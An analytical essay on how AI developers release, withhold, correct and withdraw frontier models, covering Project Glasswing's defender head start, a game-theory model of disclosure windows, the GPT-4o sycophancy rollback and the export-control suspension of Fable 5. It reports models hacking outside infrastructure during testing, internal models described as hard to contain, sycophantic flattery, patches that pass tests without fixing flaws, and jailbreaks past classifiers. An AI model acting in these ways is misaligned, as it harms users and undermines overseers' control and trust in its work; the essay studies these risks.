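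These models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often released models do such things. The incidents also happened during testing, so keeping the models from the public would not have prevented them. The harm seems to have been limited, but in January that was luck, because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to contain. Correcting a model later would not help the victims of an engineered pathogen or a successful attack on a power grid.

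### Time to adapt

OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and put regulation in place. By November 2025 it distinguished two possible futures. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies and the usual policy tools work. In the other, superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives too fast for society to adapt normally, and typical regulation can't do much. OpenAI thought that AI at about the November 2025 level belonged to the first future. For both, it wanted an equivalent of the cybersecurity field, with standards, monitoring and emergency teams that would reduce the risk to a level society could live with.

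Cybersecurity itself is now a test case. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that models were becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and that defenders had only "a narrow window" to use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems.

An optimist can take this as a sign that adaptation is possible, because the models that make attacks easier can also help defenders find and close the weaknesses first. But that helps only the organisations that act in time, and most people are slow to adopt new AI capabilities. In November 2025 OpenAI called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". People who use a chatbot only as a better search engine learn little about agents that break into networks.

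Attackers also don't have to get their models directly from a careful developer. They could use cheap open models, which the developer doesn't control, or buy access illicitly from one of its approved users. How long society has to adapt therefore depends on how quickly a cheap, good-enough model becomes widely available. A careful developer can lengthen that time only somewhat by releasing its own models slowly.

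### The effect on competitors

Each release also helps the developer's rivals, who can see what is possible and train their own models on the new model's answers. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that could come to outweigh the benefits of continuous deployment. If releases shorten the interval between models, they also leave less time to learn and adapt.

Useful ideas can spread quickly. OpenAI's long-running model posted an entry to an open contest on the public website, describing a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. An ordinary model release gives away less than this leaked training method did, and OpenAI has tried to limit what its releases give away. It hid the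 chain of thought of o1-preview, its first publicly released reasoning model, mainly to keep the reasoning honest and partly to stop others from training on it.

OpenAI replies that secrecy has dangers too. It argues that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed, so that more people can help build society's defences. Rivals would also keep improving their models without any help from its releases. This is a fair answer to the claim that withholding models would end the race, but releasing them can still speed it up. Releases also earn the developer money, and The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that OpenAI's belief in continuous progress "aligns well with their commercial strategy". The belief may still be right, but the company's interest in it is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit from releases.

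### Whether developers will hold back

OpenAI has repeatedly said it will slow down if it has to. In 2025 it named several ways to handle a model with unacceptable risks, such as limiting access to trusted users or releasing tools the model had developed rather than the model itself. Pachocki promised in September 2026 that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

OpenAI had acted on such promises the month before, when it slowed the release of Astra over possible cyber risks and introduced new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI's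 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that this had started a broader shift in the labs' thinking about scaling safely.

The delay was brief. On 1 September OpenAI said that it would soon release Astra broadly, at first limiting its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI deserves credit for changing its plans at some cost. But it could separate Astra's dangerous abilities from the rest and sell the rest, so this was an easier test of its willingness to change plans than a model whose faults affected everything it did.

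Anthropic had made a firmer commitment in its first safety framework, in 2023: it would pause the training of stronger models if its protections were not ready, whatever its competitors did. It removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026, citing competition. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* summarizes the company's position as racing its rivals rather than delaying a risky model. A serious argument for this is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the one that stopped loses the money and models it needs for safety research. The world could end up no safer, or worse off.

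Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, answered that the companies had stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He may be right about how the race began, but that doesn't settle what Anthropic should do once it is in one. The revision is still a problem for iterative deployment, which is safe only if somebody stops when the results are bad. A developer that will not pause alone may never pause, since a rival will nearly always carry on.

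Anthropic keeps some models from the public. In August 2026 it described "Model 2" as one of many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But its own staff used the model heavily for programming and generating data. A developer therefore gives up much less by not releasing a model than by not using it or not training it.

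People inside the companies doubt that this is enough. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, senior employees were the most worried, and companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In November, Mills wrote that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

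OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how representative they are. But neither company denied in its reply that such models exist, and neither named a finding that would make it stop.

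Anthropic's point about internal models also reveals a tension in the argument for iterative deployment. Some staff want the companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse for a time, but the public would stop gaining experience of successive models and developers would stop learning from public use. Iterative deployment would end if companies withheld every strong model, even though withholding one bad model protects the policy. Pachocki's answer is to rely less on each developer's judgement. He argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that safety standards should become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors or governments.

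### If capability jumps

A sudden jump in capability would contradict the premise of gradual progress. The premise that lessons carry over would probably fail too, because the developer would have learned them from a much weaker kind of model. The premise of limited harm would also fail, since the first users would have abilities that nobody had prepared safeguards for. Society would have had no intermediate models to adapt to. Real use would still reveal what the tests had missed, but only after people had the model. Almost everything would then depend on whether the developer noticed the jump before release and was willing to hold back.

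Anthropic noticed a large jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to its Mythos model, and in April 2026 it kept Mythos from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. That skill was comparatively easy to observe, because testers could set the model to work on real software and count the flaws it found. A jump in the ability to recognise tests, or to reason without writing anything down, would weaken the measurements that should reveal it. The developer might then release the model believing it was only another small step.

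## Giving defenders access first: how long should the wait be?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. Security researchers had long given defenders the same kind of head start on individual software flaws. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers and publishes the details later. The delay gives the maintainers time to write a patch (corrected code) and users time to install it.

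### The 90-day custom

According to Anthropic's summary in May, researchers by convention wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maintainers finish one early. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had since 2021 allowed 90 days for the fix and another 30 for users to install it, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*. Without a deadline, a company could leave a flaw open for years, but immediate publication would let attackers learn of it before anyone had a patch.

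*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for giving defenders access first to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, and the maintainers must be able to patch it before somebody else finds it. It must also take attackers a while to work out the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch.

AI weakens all of these conditions. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders increasingly come across the same flaws, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for months. Silvanovich now considers zero a reasonable, if imperfect, estimate of the time between a patch and an attack that exploits the flaw it fixes.

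Both organisations therefore shortened their deadlines in November 2026. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days immediately. From February 2027 it will publish after 60 days, and from January 2028 after 30. It is making the cuts gradually because software companies warned that a sudden cut would expose flaws they could not yet fix, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they were bound to miss. On 1 January 2027, Anthropic will go straight to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, though its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows another 14 days for maintainers who are making progress.

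Even if keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time than it used to, a developer can still try to keep attackers from using the best tool for finding flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders what it called "a head start". The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software also got access. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

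The best-known result came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Its team had earlier used Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, and fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla post saying that the team found 271 with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed them in Firefox 150 that same April. An attacker who got a similar model in June would have found those flaws already fixed in any up-to-date copy of Firefox.

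SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three catalogued vulnerabilities. Many of the 271 were therefore probably minor. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them, but few projects can afford to employ one long enough to find 271 flaws.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

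### A race between defender and attacker

Landolt and colleagues try to calculate how long a developer should keep the public waiting, using a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker.

The lab moves first and chooses a window of W rounds, each lasting one week. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the attacker has to use the previous one until the window ends. If W is zero, the release is public from the start. The lab can also choose an embargo, which keeps the new model from both sides for all 48 rounds of the game.

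The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw. To protect users, the defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it is using, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds. Once a patch is out, an attacker who hasn't found the flaw can also work backwards from the patch to an exploit.

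Users remain at risk after a patch ships because they take time to install it. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw, so in the game about 11% of users become safe each week and all are safe after nine weeks. In every round that the attacker uses a working exploit, the damage is proportional to the share of users still exposed.

Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last round to find how both sides would play, and repeat this for every possible window. The lab picks the one with the highest payoff:

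$$U_{\text{Lab}} = u_{\text{Def}} - c_{\text{delay}} \times \ell$$

$U_{\text{Lab}}$ is the lab's payoff. $u_{\text{Def}}$ is the defender's welfare, which is the expected damage counted as a negative number, minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. $c_{\text{delay}}$ is the penalty for withholding the AI model for one round, and $\ell$ is the number of rounds for which the lab withholds it from the attacker. $\ell$ is 0 for a public release, W for a window and 48 for an embargo.

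Each extra week of waiting does the same amount of harm, but the protection it adds eventually shrinks, since a defender who has already patched the flaw and got the fix to most users gains little from another week. The best time to end the wait is when one more week would do more harm than good.

The formula also assumes that the lab counts damage to other people as fully as its own losses. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real lab may care more about its own costs and so choose a shorter window than is best for society.

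### An example with one flaw

The paper lists each AI model's estimated chance of completing each step in a week. A step with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average, so adding these averages gives the expected time each side needs. The sums below are not in the paper. They cover a single flaw and count the weeks until the attacker has a working exploit or the defender has shipped a patch.

Suppose an attacker and a defender both have Mythos Preview. Each week, the attacker has a 0.31 probability of finding the flaw and, after finding it, a 0.26 probability of writing an exploit. On average, these steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender finds the flaw at the same rate, then has a weekly probability of 0.31 of writing a patch and 0.37 of testing it, and needs one more week to ship it. On average, this takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 weeks, so the attacker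 finishes about three weeks earlier.

If the lab limits the attacker to Opus 4.6, the probabilities fall to 0.22 and 0.14, and the attacker needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks. The defender then finishes a week and a half before the attacker.

The same sums for the other AI models, with both sides using the same one, give a more complicated picture.

| Model on both sides | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
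|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues estimate that when the attacker and defender have the same AI, the defender is on average more than four weeks ahead with GPT-4o. The attacker isn't ahead on average with o4-mini either, and takes the lead only with Opus 4.5. That lead grows with each later model. These estimates contradict the paper's general claim that an attacker with the same AI as the defender wins the race. The case for giving defenders a head start therefore depends on the AI model, and is much stronger for Mythos Preview than for the models of two years earlier.

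A defender who ships a patch first can still suffer damage, because users are slow to install it and the attacker can learn from it. In the full game, which accounts for this, a public release of Mythos Preview leaves the defender about as badly off as a public release of GPT-4o, because faster patching roughly offsets the more frequent attacks.

In the one-flaw example, most of the benefit comes from keeping the new model away from the attacker. This slows the attacker by about 4.6 weeks, while moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview saves the defender three weeks.

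### How the calculated wait compares with the real one

Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates from the range of their estimates and solved the game for each. With a single flaw and the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, giving the defender access first was best in 95% of the draws. The median window was 12 weeks, and most fell between 9 and 15 weeks. With two flaws, the central estimates give a window of 24 weeks.

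Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. That nine-week gap is at the short end of the range for one flaw and well below the result for two. It is also shorter than the old 90-day custom, under which a maintainer who received a report on 7 April could have expected the details to stay private until 6 July.

Some defenders had a much longer head start than others. The organisations added in the June expansion, which made up three quarters of the eventual partners, got access at most a week before the public launch, while the first partners had several weeks more.

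But the wait continued after 9 June for attackers who could not get past Fable 5's classifiers, because they still lacked the ability that had worried Anthropic. In the game, the attacker gets full access on the day the window closes, and Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards to future work. A developer with effective safeguards can reasonably end the wait for ordinary users much sooner than 12 or 24 weeks, while blocking dangerous requests for longer.

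Anthropic also announced no fixed date. It said in May that it would release models of this class once it had much stronger safeguards, whereas the lab in the game commits to W in advance. A condition like Anthropic's protects the public better if the safeguards take longer than expected. With a published date, everyone knows how long they have to finish, which is what makes the 90-day custom work.

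### How far to trust the numbers

All of this depends on rates that no one measured. Landolt and colleagues estimated them by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulate a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The panel read each AI model's benchmark results and system card, then estimated the model's weekly chances of success. This method at least makes the assumptions explicit. But five personas run on one model are likely to share its mistakes, so the spread of their answers probably understates how uncertain the rates are.

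The defender's rates for writing and testing patches affect the outcome most, and there is some reason to think the assumed rates are too high. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex flaws. Both had a low rate of complete fixes that left the rest of the program's behaviour unchanged. They often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The flaws were difficult and neither model was Mythos Preview, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, if Mythos Preview wrote good patches at half the assumed rate, the defender in the one-flaw example would need 13.4 weeks and would lose even to an attacker with Opus 4.6.

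Some of the other simplifications also favour the defender. For example, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. But the game also assumes that the attacker cares only about doing damage and gives up nothing by attacking, which probably makes the harm larger than it would be in practice.

Landolt and colleagues chose a value for the harm from delay rather than estimating it. They tried several values and settled on 0.05 a week, which lies in the range where a limited window is best. At that value, withholding the AI model for a week does a twentieth as much harm as one working exploit does in a week when nobody has a patch. A 24-week wait then does 1.2 units of harm and prevents 3.48. It would break even if the harm from delay were 0.145 a week, and nobody has shown that the true value is lower than that. The 95% figure does not cover this uncertainty, because the draws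 vary the rates but not the harm from delay.

Another result suggests treating the precise lengths with caution. By the same method, OpenAI should have kept o4-mini from the public for a median of 25 weeks, twice the wait for Mythos Preview, and the benefit to defenders would have been nearly twice as large. Both figures are higher because slower AI prolongs the race and because the attacker in the game is always trying, however weak the tools. The game is therefore more useful for explaining why a head start helps than for identifying which AI models need one.

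The game also covers too few flaws. Going from one flaw to two doubled the window, and the calculation becomes too large to run beyond three. Glasswing's partners found thousands, with many teams working at once. The game can't be used to work out how long the wait should be in that case, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate to thousands of weeks.

### Rivals, leaks and the size of the jump

The game also assumes that the attacker cannot get anything better than the previous AI model until the lab allows it. But a partner's account could leak, or a rival could release an equally capable model. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs for later, although it may set the practical limit on any wait. Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

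Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how soon other developers might catch up. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If other developers kept to the trend, a 12-week window would end before they caught up, even at the low end of that interval. A 24-week window would end in time on the central estimate, but not at the low end. Developers can also beat the trend, as OpenAI did by two or three months with GPT-5.5.

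Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but Glasswing included up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and reported four others that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's real advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

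If defenders could already find most flaws with public models, exclusive access helped them less than one might infer from the 271 Firefox flaws, and defenders outside Glasswing could have started searching while they waited. But if the large jump was in writing exploits, attackers stood to gain a great deal from the new model, so withholding it was more valuable.

### Whether patching is the real limit

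A head start is useful only if defenders can turn what they find into fixes. The security company VulnCheck harshly criticised progress on fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November. It noted that Anthropic had found 37,966 possible flaws, but that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 were with maintainers and not marked as fixed.

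The 217 is too low as a count of fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which lists 629 reported flaws that maintainers have patched. The 217 includes only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's total was 421 in September, so maintainers had patched about 200 more flaws in two months, rather than 15. Both the 217 and the 629 cover only Anthropic's open-source work and leave out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, so they can't show whether Glasswing as a whole succeeded.

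Even the better number is only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. That share should rise, since many of the reports were recent, but patching is slow. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, had recorded 97 patches by 22 May, so maintainers released about three a day between then and November. At that rate, they would need almost four years to resolve the reports still open, without counting new ones. Some reports are wrong or duplicate known flaws, so the true backlog is smaller, but a window of 12 or 24 weeks would still be far too short to clear it.

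Writing the patch is only part of the delay. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Much of the backlog builds up before patching, because people have to check that each finding is real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws. They confirmed 94% of those, including flaws somebody had already reported and ones the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

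The delay in checking also causes problems. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. This gap makes it harder for a busy volunteer to decide what to fix first.

In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request findings directly, which gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to check them. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from the company. Poireault reported that of the 34 Stenberg had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. According to Cornelißen, curl now receives so many reports from all sources that it accepts those of low and medium severity only in public, which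 leaves no private period to prepare a fix for those flaws.

VulnCheck also argued that the danger was exaggerated, because it knew of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it could trace to Anthropic. The low number might mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis by advertising its products, though its individual figures were correct.

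Organisations that own the code have much less trouble keeping up. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed this largely to customers fixing their own software, without having to go through volunteers. Mozilla was in a similar position with Firefox. For organisations like these, a wait of around 12 weeks seems defensible, provided they get access on the first day.

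Open-source projects would gain more from people to check the reports and write the fixes than from a longer wait. Anthropic has begun to pay for some of this work through outside security firms and a partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation. A developer that can keep its lead for only a few months would do well to arrange such help before the first partner gets access, and to send maintainers the few most important flaws before the thousands of less urgent ones.

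## Correcting, suspending or withdrawing a released model

The developer of a hosted model can act for all its users at once, whereas a software patch helps only the users who install it. The developer can act in four main ways.

Adjusting safeguards changes what a model will do while keeping it available. The developer might add or loosen a classifier, or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). In a rollback, the developer replaces the released version with an earlier one. In a suspension, it switches off access because of a problem. Retirement is a planned end to access, usually to move people to a newer model. Suspension and retirement differ in their reasons and preparation, not in how long the model is gone, because a suspension can become permanent and a developer can reverse a retirement.

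These measures also require different amounts of knowledge. To adjust a safeguard well, the developer has to know what is going wrong. To roll back a model, it only needs to know that the previous version didn't have the fault, though it also loses the new version's improvements. It can suspend a model on suspicion alone. A developer in a hurry may therefore start with a broader measure than the fault requires and refine it later.

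### Planning before anything goes wrong

In 2023 there was little public work on what a developer should do if a model proved dangerous after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, proposed that developers prepare for this as computer security teams prepare for a break-in. They expected testing to miss some dangers and others to arise later, when users connected a model to new tools or found ways to make it work for longer on its own.

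The paper proposes five kinds of correction, which can be combined. A developer can block or approve particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its features or outputs, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send each hour. This makes AI agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a list it had drawn up beforehand, such as emergency services. Because it has this list, it doesn't have to shut the model down.

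Most of the work of correcting a released model comes before an incident. The developer decides what would trigger a correction and who has the authority to order it, and arranges a fallback for customers. It then monitors the model's use, carries out the correction when necessary, and afterwards repairs the model, restores service and looks for the cause. Some corrections could be automatic, for failures that would spread before people could meet to discuss them.

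O'Brien and colleagues also explained why companies might hesitate to withdraw a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on costs far more, and may send those businesses to a less careful competitor.

Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member had published a safety framework by February 2026. The core components it lists do not include plans for withdrawing a model. A follow-up to the 2023 proposal, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), stressed that corrections also depend on continuous logging and monitoring.

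Outsiders can help with the monitoring if they have somewhere to report what they find. After the government forced it to suspend Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch such channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and can tell other affected companies. But the channel covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports, and most other labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

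A company can miss a fault for a long time even with these measures in place. Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI noticed within three days that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had begun releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

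By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI thus used two of the four measures, first a quick adjustment and then a slower but more complete remedy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to how the company trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but the company initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been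 holding sycophancy in check.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided whether to launch measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

The warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

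The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, and a company that stopped every release because a tester had a vague misgiving would release very little. But the trial was poor evidence against this misgiving. People tend to like flattery, at least for a while, so a model that had learned to please them could be expected to do well in a trial that measured whether they were pleased. The trial therefore shared the weakness of the new training signal. OpenAI also had no urgent reason to release the update that week, and a few days' delay to find out what the testers had noticed would have done little harm.

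OpenAI changed its release process in response. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the trial results were good. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to its staff's impressions, and planned to let users opt in to early testing of some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to find the changes subtle. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second, fuller explanation to a good report on a service outage.

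### Retiring GPT-4o, twice

The rollback was technically simple because OpenAI still had the previous version, and few people had grown used to the update in the few days it was available. Removing GPT-4o entirely was much harder. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for trying to please people.

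OpenAI (2026) gives two reasons for restoring GPT-4o. Some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company used their comments to develop GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose how friendly or enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that it did.

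A developer can retire a model from one product and keep running it in another. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task (according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). The retirement also did not affect programmers who used the model through OpenAI's API.

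OpenAI justified the second retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT still had at least the 500 million weekly users it had the previous April, that could be about half a million people. The percentage also understates demand if it counts people on the free plan, who could not choose the model. Still, a company can't run every old model forever, and this time users had two weeks' notice and a replacement that OpenAI had adjusted with them in mind.

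OpenAI withdrew one version in April for being too eager to please, and four months later customers wanted the model back partly for its warmth. Thumbs-up ratings don't distinguish warmth from flattery. The protest was good evidence that the first retirement had been too abrupt, but much weaker evidence that the model was good for the people who missed it.

### How an order about foreigners shut down Fable 5 for everyone

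OpenAI chose what to do about GPT-4o and when to do it, but Anthropic had no such choice with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch, Anthropic received a US government directive under export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. The order covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

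Export controls can apply within the United States because US law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models. The company faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 董's *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

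The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account may show where a customer lives or pays, but a person in Chicago may be a French citizen. Many requests also come from software that other companies have built on the model, so Anthropic may not know who typed them. It could obey only by switching both models off for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

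A list of approved users, which O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023, might have kept part of the service running. The order in which access returned supports this. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, while Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, stayed offline. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

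### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and produced code showing how to exploit one. Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reports that Lutnick warned in his letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He did not say which specific finding the warning was based on.

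There was a reasonable case for alarm. Anthropic itself had considered models of this class too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, so a way past those safeguards mattered more than it would in a weaker model. Officials could not know on the first day whether a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A foreign intelligence service that found a bypass would not report it. The administration also complained about the company's response, and a senior official said in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) that its conduct had damaged the government's trust.

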